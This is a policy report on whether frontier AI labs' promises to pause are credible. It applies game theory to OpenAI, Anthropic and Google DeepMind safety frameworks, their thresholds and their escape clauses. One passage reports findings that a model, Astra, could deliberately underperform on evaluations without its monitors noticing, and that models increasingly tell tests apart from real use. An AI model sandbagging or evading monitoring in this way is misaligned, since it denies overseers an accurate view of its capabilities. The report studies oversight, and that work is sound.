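# Unilateral Pause Commitments by Frontier AI Labs: What Would Make Them Credible, and Whether They Test a Lab's Legitimacy

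## What a promise to pause is, and what makes a promise believable

A unilateral pause commitment is a promise by an AI company to stop a named activity, such as training or releasing a new model, if a stated danger sign appears, whatever its rivals do. People ask for such promises because many leaders and researchers at frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained, warn that the technology could slip out of human control but keep building it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

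The remark is literally correct, since a lab that wanted to halt its own work could do so. But it also implies that people who could stop, and don't, can't really believe their own warnings. Labs usually reply that a lone halt would give the lead to somebody less careful. A promise to pause is a sort of compromise between these positions. The lab may carry on today, but it has to say in advance what would make it stop and give outsiders some reason to believe it.

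### Four different promises

Talk of "pausing" runs together at least four things a lab might promise.

One is an unconditional halt, starting now. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, written in response to the July letter, demands this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the letter appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, compared AI to a bridge. If engineers disagreed that badly about whether a bridge would kill everyone on it, he said, the authorities would close it the same day. Credibility is hardly an issue for this kind of halt, because people can see whether the lab has stopped.

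A unilateral pause commitment is different because the lab promises to stop in the future if a trigger, a condition it sets in advance, is met. Holden Karnofsky described the general form in a September 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, calling such promises "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the lab will delay release or development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to coach a malicious amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. A lab with such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A lab that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

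Karnofsky likes this kind of promise partly because people who disagree about AI can sign the same text. Those who think the dangerous capability is close expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote expect to pay for little beyond some testing. But a promise that requires almost nothing of its signers on the day they sign also gives observers almost no evidence that day of who means it.

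Several labs put such promises into their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of model capability to required safeguards. As Karnofsky described them in 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ruled out further development of any model still rated "critical" risk after safeguards, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Anthropic has since withdrawn that commitment.

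A reciprocal pause pledge is a promise to stop only if the other major labs credibly do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the thinking behind it as a consensus among America's AI builders that no lab can risk slowing down alone. For somebody who holds that view, a reciprocal pledge is the only sensible kind. But a lab can keep such a pledge without ever pausing if its rivals never do, so it doesn't answer Sinofsky.

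Finally, a lab can promise to use its judgment. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework leaned this way. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it would choose the safeguards for each danger case by case. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem with such promises in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that countries with sound policies would get larger aid allotments and the rest would get smaller ones. But it had not fixed the baseline allotments, which would themselves be a matter of judgment. The announcement was hard to take seriously because nobody could have checked afterwards whether any country had gained or lost.

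These types of commitment overlap. If only the lab can say whether its trigger has been met, a unilateral commitment is a promise to use judgment, with more documentation. If a clause lets the lab continue while rivals continue, the commitment becomes a reciprocal pledge.

### Cheap talk

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin defined the term as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may still affect what the listener believes. They thought such messages could be useful. In their first example, a firm wants to put an able worker in a demanding job and a less able one in an easy job, and the worker wants the same match. The firm can believe the worker when she says which type she is, because she would lose by lying.

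Farrell and Rabin proposed two tests for statements of intent. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. In their example of a statement that fails both tests, Susan promises Roberto that she will work hard on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Susan's promise is not self-signalling, because she wants Roberto to believe it whatever she plans to do, and it is not self-committing, because she does better by slacking even if he believes her.

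A bare promise to pause looks a lot like Susan's. A lab that fully intends to carry on past its trigger would presumably still like people to believe it will stop, since a reputation for restraint helps with regulators and recruiting. But their belief doesn't by itself give the lab a reason to stop when the time comes, because the benefits of being believed come well before the temptation to continue.

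Reciprocal pledges may do somewhat better. Farrell and Rabin also discussed two hunters who each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. The announcement "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag wants to do the same. If all the labs would truly rather stop together than race together, their pledges have the same structure. But the announcement still isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other goes after the stag (8 instead of 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such talk achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin took his argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to go after the stag.

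AI companies' records on earlier promises give some idea of how far to trust new ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on commitments they had made to the US government, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. A company's promise is therefore some evidence of what it will do, but how much depends heavily on the company. The scored items included publishing safety evaluations and paying outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. Companies give up far less by doing these things than by halting a flagship model, so the scores probably overstate how well they would keep a promise to pause.

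### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise is easier to believe when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The theory of how to arrange this comes mostly from the study of bargaining and war. Schelling started from the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. For example, a buyer might value a house at $20,000 but want to pay only $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 won't persuade the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, and he need only show the seller the bet to prove it.

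But as Schelling pointed out, the seller can find the third party and offer a little money to cancel the bet. A penalty is therefore credible only to the extent that the person who could waive it would refuse to.

A pause promise differs from the house buyer's trick because the lab is trying to reassure people, not to pressure them. Schelling also discussed promises of this kind, and argued that a bargain needs one whenever it leaves either side an incentive to cheat. His example was a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay.

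In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It *ties its hands* when it ensures that it will suffer later if it doesn't follow through, typically by making a public vow that its own voters would punish it for breaking. It *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it can't recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal, and Fearon said he was puzzled that real leaders sometimes seem to.

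For a lab, tying hands might mean making a public pledge clear enough that staff and customers would recognise a breach, or signing a contract that pays out if one occurs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also applied the idea to AI in 2023, classing public commitments to test AI models as tying hands. Sinking costs would mean something like holding back a finished product and losing the sales.

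*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader's resolve. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of signal. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word, as with a deposit. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a message more believable only when they were high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low. A lab could imitate a reducible cost by placing money in escrow and getting it back if it halts when it said it would. All of this evidence is about states and threats of force, so it applies to companies and AI only by analogy.

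### When a lab keeps its word

The logic of tied hands fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders catch the lab breaking its promise, *L* the penalty if they do, and *G* what the lab gains by going on instead of stopping. A lab that looks only to its own advantage keeps its word when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

The figures below are invented, purely to show how the terms interact.

| Invented case | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *G* | The lab |
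| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague trigger, escape clause | 0.5 | $8bn | $4bn | $10bn | goes on |
| Clear trigger, escape clause | 0.9 | $8bn | $7.2bn | $10bn | goes on |
| Clear trigger, no escape clause | 0.9 | $12bn | $10.8bn | $10bn | stops |
| The same promise, bigger prize | 0.9 | $12bn | $10.8bn | $50bn | goes on |

**A clear trigger raises *p*.** If the trigger is "unacceptable risk", a lab can cross it and sincerely deny having done so. Schelling thought that a believable commitment should leave as little room as possible for discretion and should attach to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. One of his examples was penalizing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. A test score is a similarly arbitrary stand-in for danger. But with an $8bn penalty and a $10bn gain, the lab continues even if discovery is certain, so better monitoring alone would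 not make the promise believable in the top two rows.

**Removing escape clauses raises *L*.** An escape clause lets the lab carry on even though the trigger has been met. A lab that uses one has technically kept its promise, so angry customers or employees have less to hold against it. Schelling made the same point about wage talks. If a union can swap its stated wage demand for fringe benefits that nobody can price, it has an "out", so everyone takes the demand less seriously.

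**Past losses change none of the three terms**, because the money is gone whatever the lab does next. But a past loss can change an observer's guess about what sort of lab this is, and in particular how large *G* looks to the lab itself. A lab that truly expects catastrophe will count that harm against the profit from going on, so its *G* may be small or even negative. Suppose an observer starts at even odds between a careful lab and a reckless one, and thinks a careful lab would accept a $1bn loss to keep a safety promise 80% of the time and a reckless one 20% of the time. If the lab takes the loss, the observer should become 80% confident that it is careful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asked for roughly this kind of evidence in August 2026, arguing that labs should make some real sacrifices under their existing rules even when a rule has come to look dumb.

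That inference is weaker than it looks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why in the case of governments, asking how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state that expects an enormous prize later will willingly accept losses now to look restrained. Similarly, in the lab example, a reckless lab that expects to gain $10bn later has every reason to accept a $1bn loss now. If it would do so 70% of the time, the observer's confidence after seeing the loss is only about 53%.

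**An outside party can take the decision away from the lab.** *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is either significantly costly or impossible. The rule above covers only the costly sort. As an example of the impossible sort, Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. The equivalent for a lab is a party it doesn't control, perhaps a regulator with legal power, that can start the pause or keep it in force. The lab's own calculation about *p*, *L* and *G* then no longer matters. An outsider who can only publish a finding raises *p* but leaves the choice with the lab. Even with a real veto, the commitment depends on the outsider, whom somebody may pressure, just as the house seller could seek out the third party to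 the bet.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. With *G* at $50bn and *p* at 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed about $56bn. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to an actor that expects powerful AI to multiply its wealth or leave no one able to punish it. They add that intentions can also drift, because the people in charge and their aims change. A chief executive's promise is therefore weak evidence of what a successor will do.

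### Legitimacy, and what the test would be

In this report, a lab is legitimate if outsiders should accept its claim that building frontier AI serves safety. A lab can be lawful and popular with its customers and still not deserve to have that claim believed. A legitimacy test is a condition the lab must meet before outsiders should accept the claim. This report examines one possible test, which is whether the lab has made a believable promise to stop unilaterally when the danger grows too great.

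Judging a lab's legitimacy by its promise to pause is a proposal, not an agreed standard. People who want an immediate halt would still consider a lab that passed this test to be doing something indefensible, while supporters of reciprocal pledges would say that it requires a gesture that rivals will ignore. Other critics would test for something else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, faults Anthropic for focusing, since its first safety policy, on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm that current AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Even a fully credible promise to pause would not address that complaint.

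## The trigger: what starts the halt and what ends it

A lab needs several steps to turn a pledge to stop "when the danger grows too great" into an actual halt. It names a capability threshold and tests its models for that capability. Someone then judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the pledge requires a response specified in advance. If that response is a halt, the pledge must also state the condition for restarting.

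METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It defines thresholds as points at which capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". As with Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the promise to stop matters mostly when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

### Three labs' thresholds

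OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

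Parts of this threshold are easy to check, such as whether an exploit works. But OpenAI gave no number for "many" and no list of systems that count as hardened, so two competent testers could look at the same ten exploits and disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement has a different problem, which is that a lab may not be able to tell in time that a model has crossed it. One way to cross it is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator and which is hard to test for. The other is to produce a generation's worth of improvement (OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months. A lab could measure that speedup, but if it waits for the measurement before halting, the dangerous period will already have lasted months.

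OpenAI tests for these capabilities mainly with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model has crossed the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study. The scores don't bind the panel, which applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. OpenAI promises the full set of automated tests before deployment. But whether the framework covers a model partway through training depends on the company's own forecast of how dangerous it might be by then, even though the threshold is supposed to stop development.

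If a model is Critical, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Other parts of the framework require safeguards that reduce the risk during development, so a fairer reading is that OpenAI must write the standard, meet it, and satisfy its own panel that it has, although the literal wording would end the halt once the standard is written. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, but it was still rewriting the document after concluding that its Astra model might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

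In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, described the safeguards such a model needs, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had spent the preceding weeks strengthening those safeguards. But it published the standard only when it announced that Astra had met it, so an outsider reading the framework in July could not have known what would end a halt.

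OpenAI's restart conditions for particular pieces of paused work also varied in how easily anyone could check them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), research jobs that ran untrusted code had to move into more strongly isolated environments, which an inspector could confirm. The largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment", but OpenAI did not say how much. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that continuing any frontier run of this kind should require structured safety documentation. That would be a better restart condition, because the lab would have to make the case for going on. However, OpenAI described full safety cases, of the sort other safety-critical industries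 use, as an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic's main threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) placed it at the point where a model could squeeze "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Under Anthropic's July 2026 revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

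- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

"Double the rate" is a more demanding threshold than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9 times (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for growth of 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not come close to that. Staff costs and past trends can be measured at least roughly, but the rate of progress without AI's help and the share of any speedup due to automation have to be estimated.

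Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the threshold has been crossed. Crossing it doesn't oblige the company to halt unilaterally, so the policy sets no condition for restarting. The company's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and published risk reports. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer also make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. It does promise delays in some competitive situations, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

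Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Testers run early-warning evaluations to give notice before a model reaches one of these levels. The same update added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The evaluations produce measurable results, but the decision rests on the company's own "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Presumably such a determination also settles when paused work may resume, so it is the closest thing to a restart condition. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

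### When the tests don't settle it

A lab might halt only if somebody has shown that the model is dangerous, or it might halt unless it can rule the danger out. When test results are ambiguous, these standards often lead to different decisions, because tests are much better at finding a capability than at proving it absent. A model that fails to break into a hardened system may just have had poor tools, which is why OpenAI treats any one-off test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

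A model may also do badly on tests on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Those findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they aren't evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But they make it less reassuring when an evaluation finds no dangerous capabilities.

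Suppose, for illustration, that a lab sees a 30% chance that its new model is over the line, and that its test catches 70% of such models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is over the line is about 11%. If the model can hide its abilities well enough that the test catches only 40%, the chance is about 20%. In both cases, a lab that halts only on proof of danger would continue, while a lab that has to rule danger out would halt unless it accepted that much risk.

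Labs sometimes use the stricter standard already. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and the company restricted some work on the model without waiting for proof.

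OpenAI took another 25 days to confirm that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then concluded that "all together" the evidence put Astra over the threshold. A rule that required certainty would have delayed the restrictions by more than three weeks.

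The "cannot rule out" standard also needs a number, such as a 5% chance that the model is over the line, because nobody can rule out anything entirely. The estimate behind it will be rough, but without a number a lab could read the words strictly enough to halt every ambitious project or loosely enough to always say it had ruled the danger out. This stricter standard will also stop some models that turn out to be harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm a missed dangerous model could do. For a model that could attack critical systems on its own, a few weeks' delay looks minor to anybody who takes the labs' own warnings at face value.

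### The lab that would pay is the judge

Even with a good standard of proof, the company that would lose money by halting currently decides whether the standard has been met. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was one of Anthropic's own arguments against its old policy. The company reasoned that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed.

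The incentive is worse than an ordinary temptation to break a promise. A lab that keeps training after declaring the threshold crossed has publicly broken its word, but if it decides the threshold is still some way off, outsiders can't see any breach and its chance of getting caught, *p*, is close to zero. If the evidence is mixed and the decision is a holistic judgment, even sincere people with a product to ship will probably find the reassuring evidence a bit more convincing than they should.

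Anthropic treated this as a reason to give up the pause commitment. One could accept the whole argument and instead conclude that the commitment should stay, but that someone else should decide when a halt is due. Anthropic's partial answer is that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk reports. That explains why handing over the decision would be difficult, but it doesn't make the lab a better judge of when to halt.

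The new policy probably makes honest declarations more likely, because a declaration now has much milder consequences for Anthropic. For the same reason, a declaration now protects the public less. Anthropic still has some of its old incentive not to declare a crossing, since a crossing makes external review compulsory if the company has significantly redacted the public version of its risk report.

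OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and later that it was, under a framework that called for a halt. This is some evidence against the cynical prediction that no lab would ever declare that it had crossed a threshold if doing so were expensive. But OpenAI also decided how much work had to stop, so the declaration restricted it less than the wording suggests. Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show at least 200 of its employees its unredacted risk reports and to let staff report breaches anonymously, and OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results. These rules make it harder to hide that a threshold has been crossed, but they depend on staff being willing to object even though they may own shares in the company.

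### Moving the threshold

A lab can also avoid crossing a line by redrawing it. Anthropic's thresholds for AI research have changed repeatedly since it introduced them:

| Date | Threshold for AI research | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | Anthropic adds the threshold |
| March 2025 | Either fully automating entry-level research work, or causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Two separate levels |
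| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | One level again; the entry-level one disappears |
| April 2026 | The same basic idea, with a revised working definition | "Mostly clarificatory", by Anthropic's account, with some changes of substance |
| July 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the rate of progress through automation | Constant or slowing overall progress doesn't count as acceleration, however much AI contributes |

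The February change mattered most. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had already been interpreting the higher of its two 2025 levels as compressing two years into one, so that level stayed roughly where it was. But the change removed the lower level, which a model would have reached if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only researcher. Under the 2025 policy, such a model would have obliged Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company no longer commits to producing one.

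The July change is subtler. Under it, AI can double the rate of progress without meeting the doubling route, if progress only keeps its normal pace. Suppose chips become scarce, so that the effective scale of training would grow only threefold in a year without AI's help, but grows ninefold with it. Ninefold growth would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress. But ninefold is a normal year's growth in Anthropic's example, so the doubling route isn't met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well stay steady if the forces slowing it persist.

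That is a sensible definition of a runaway, but it works less well as a trigger for caution, because AI could be supplying half the progress before the threshold is crossed. If the chip shortage then ended and AI still doubled the rate, growth could jump to 81 times with no further improvement in the AI's research ability. Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed early, but only if it expected the jump.

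At least one revision has made the policy stricter. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current version covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also publishes its changes with reasons, and conceded in July that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the record doesn't prove bad faith. But an honest lab and an evasive one would both rewrite a vague threshold as their models got close to it, because that is when the vagueness starts to matter. OpenAI is rewriting its own framework at the same stage. Outsiders can't tell from a revision alone which kind of lab made it, so a threshold that a lab can revise as its models approach it is weak evidence of what the lab will do.

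### Do fixed tests go out of date?

Labs can reasonably reply that a threshold tied to fixed tests would soon depend on bad ones. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, explaining that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative" and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. It had already demoted one trigger, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own, after deciding that the levels it first had in mind didn't justify the stronger safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's experience with Astra also supports this reply, because a test is of little use for assessing the next model once a model that may have seen it before scores 100%.

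The reply is right about tests, but it doesn't cover everything the labs have changed. A lab can replace an outdated test without changing the threshold, the standard of proof or the required response. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this by requiring the company to show, using whatever tests were best at the time, that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Dropping the entry-level research threshold in 2026 was a different kind of change, which better tests wouldn't have required.

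A lab can also set rules for replacing tests. It could adopt new tests that might catch more immediately, but wait to remove an old test until the models that test might have stopped are no longer under consideration. This would sometimes keep a lab temporarily bound by a test that is too strict. Schelling's preference for visible, somewhat arbitrary lines suggests that this drawback is acceptable, because a lab that may discard any test it considers too strict keeps nearly all of its discretion.

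### A specimen trigger clause

The clause below is an illustration with invented figures, and no lab has adopted it. Its subject, cyberattack, comes from OpenAI, and its testing interval comes from Anthropic's 2024 policy. That policy called for a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements.

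1. A model crosses the threshold if, given only a goal and standard tools, it can break into at least three of the ten fully updated systems named in the annex through previously unknown flaws.
2. The lab tests each frontier model at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, after every six months of further improvements, and before any internal use. It tests a version that does not refuse.
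3. The halt begins unless both the lab and a named assessor it does not control put the chance that the model has crossed at under 5%. A late, missing or inconclusive test counts as a crossing.
4. Within 48 hours, the lab stops training the model and stops all use of it except safety testing and repairs to safeguards.
5. The lab may add tests at any time. It may remove or relax a test, or raise the threshold, only for models whose training starts at least six months after it publishes the change.
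6. Work resumes when the assessor confirms in writing that the safeguards listed in the annex, which the lab published before training began, are in place and have withstood 30 days of expert attack. The lab's own finding that they are sufficient does not end the halt.

If such a clause had bound OpenAI, its admission on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability would probably have stopped all training of Astra. Its favourable judgment of its own safeguards on 1 September would not have restarted the training. The clause would have stopped the work even if Astra had turned out to be harmless, and it gives the assessor a great deal of power over a company that may be right.

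## Escape clauses: terms that let a lab carry on

Most of the leading labs' policies make an exception for what rivals do, though the specimen clause above does not. Such an exception may lower the safeguards the lab needs before it resumes, or cancel the duty to stop. It can also be part of the trigger's definition, where readers are less likely to notice it.

### From an emergency footnote to a general exception

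Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) promised a pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, and it ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were already dangerous. The policy sorted models into levels by how much risk they added to a baseline, and it left other companies' language models out of that baseline. Anthropic wrote that the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

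The policy contained one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote in their review. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. A competitor that was merely careless or ahead would not have fitted that description.

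Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. In the March 2025 version of the policy, the exception applies if another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

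Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the stronger security was in place. Anthropic could have used the exception to lower the required level of security and resume training without making the model any harder to steal.

The justification had changed too. In the 2023 example, AI had to be useful in averting the catastrophe. From 2024, it was enough that Anthropic's carrying on wouldn't make things much worse. The clause didn't require a bad actor or a rival that had already crossed the threshold, and it set no limit on how far the safeguards could fall. Because it was a footnote to the rule for amending the policy, using it would presumably have required the approval of Anthropic's board. Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of the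 old policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many people nevertheless thought the pause commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

### Anthropic's Appendix A

When Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment in February 2026, it also reversed the default. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A of the July 2026 policy sets out three scenarios:

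| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | When the duty to delay ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it can make the argument, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
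| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as well as those competitors, as far as it can tell | When it matches them and, by implication, when any of them can no longer make the argument |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | There is no firm duty to delay |

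"Highly capable" here means over the automated-research threshold, so a model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger either duty to delay.

The scenario in which Anthropic leads looks most like a unilateral pause, but the duty to delay has a built-in time limit. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, stops, and regards a lead of under three months as insignificant. If its rivals keep up their pace, the duty lasts about six months, even if Anthropic still can't argue that its model is safe. Anthropic also needs "clear evidence" of its lead before the duty begins, but only has to stop believing in that lead for the duty to end.

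The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is closer to a reciprocal pledge, although it depends on rivals being safe rather than on their stopping. One careless company would keep it from applying. If that company is also close behind, Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead either, so neither scenario requires a delay. People who worry about an AI race worry most about this situation. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and in those cases it will use its best judgment.

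Anthropic still accepts some constraints in this gap. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy) must both approve the risk report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to say so when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

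In one respect, the new policy has fewer exceptions than the old one. Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, whereas under the 2024 footnote it could have loosened those too. But Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it found it couldn't keep this promise.

### OpenAI's clause

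OpenAI put its own exception into the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It may then lower the safeguards that it requires for that type of capability, but only if it:

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
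- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, made the clause sound slightly narrower than it is. It mentioned only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, but under the framework, a rival that has built such a system and kept it private could also count.

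These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, and the duty to announce the change is especially useful. But staying "more protective" than the other developer is a weak requirement when that developer has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would meet it. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

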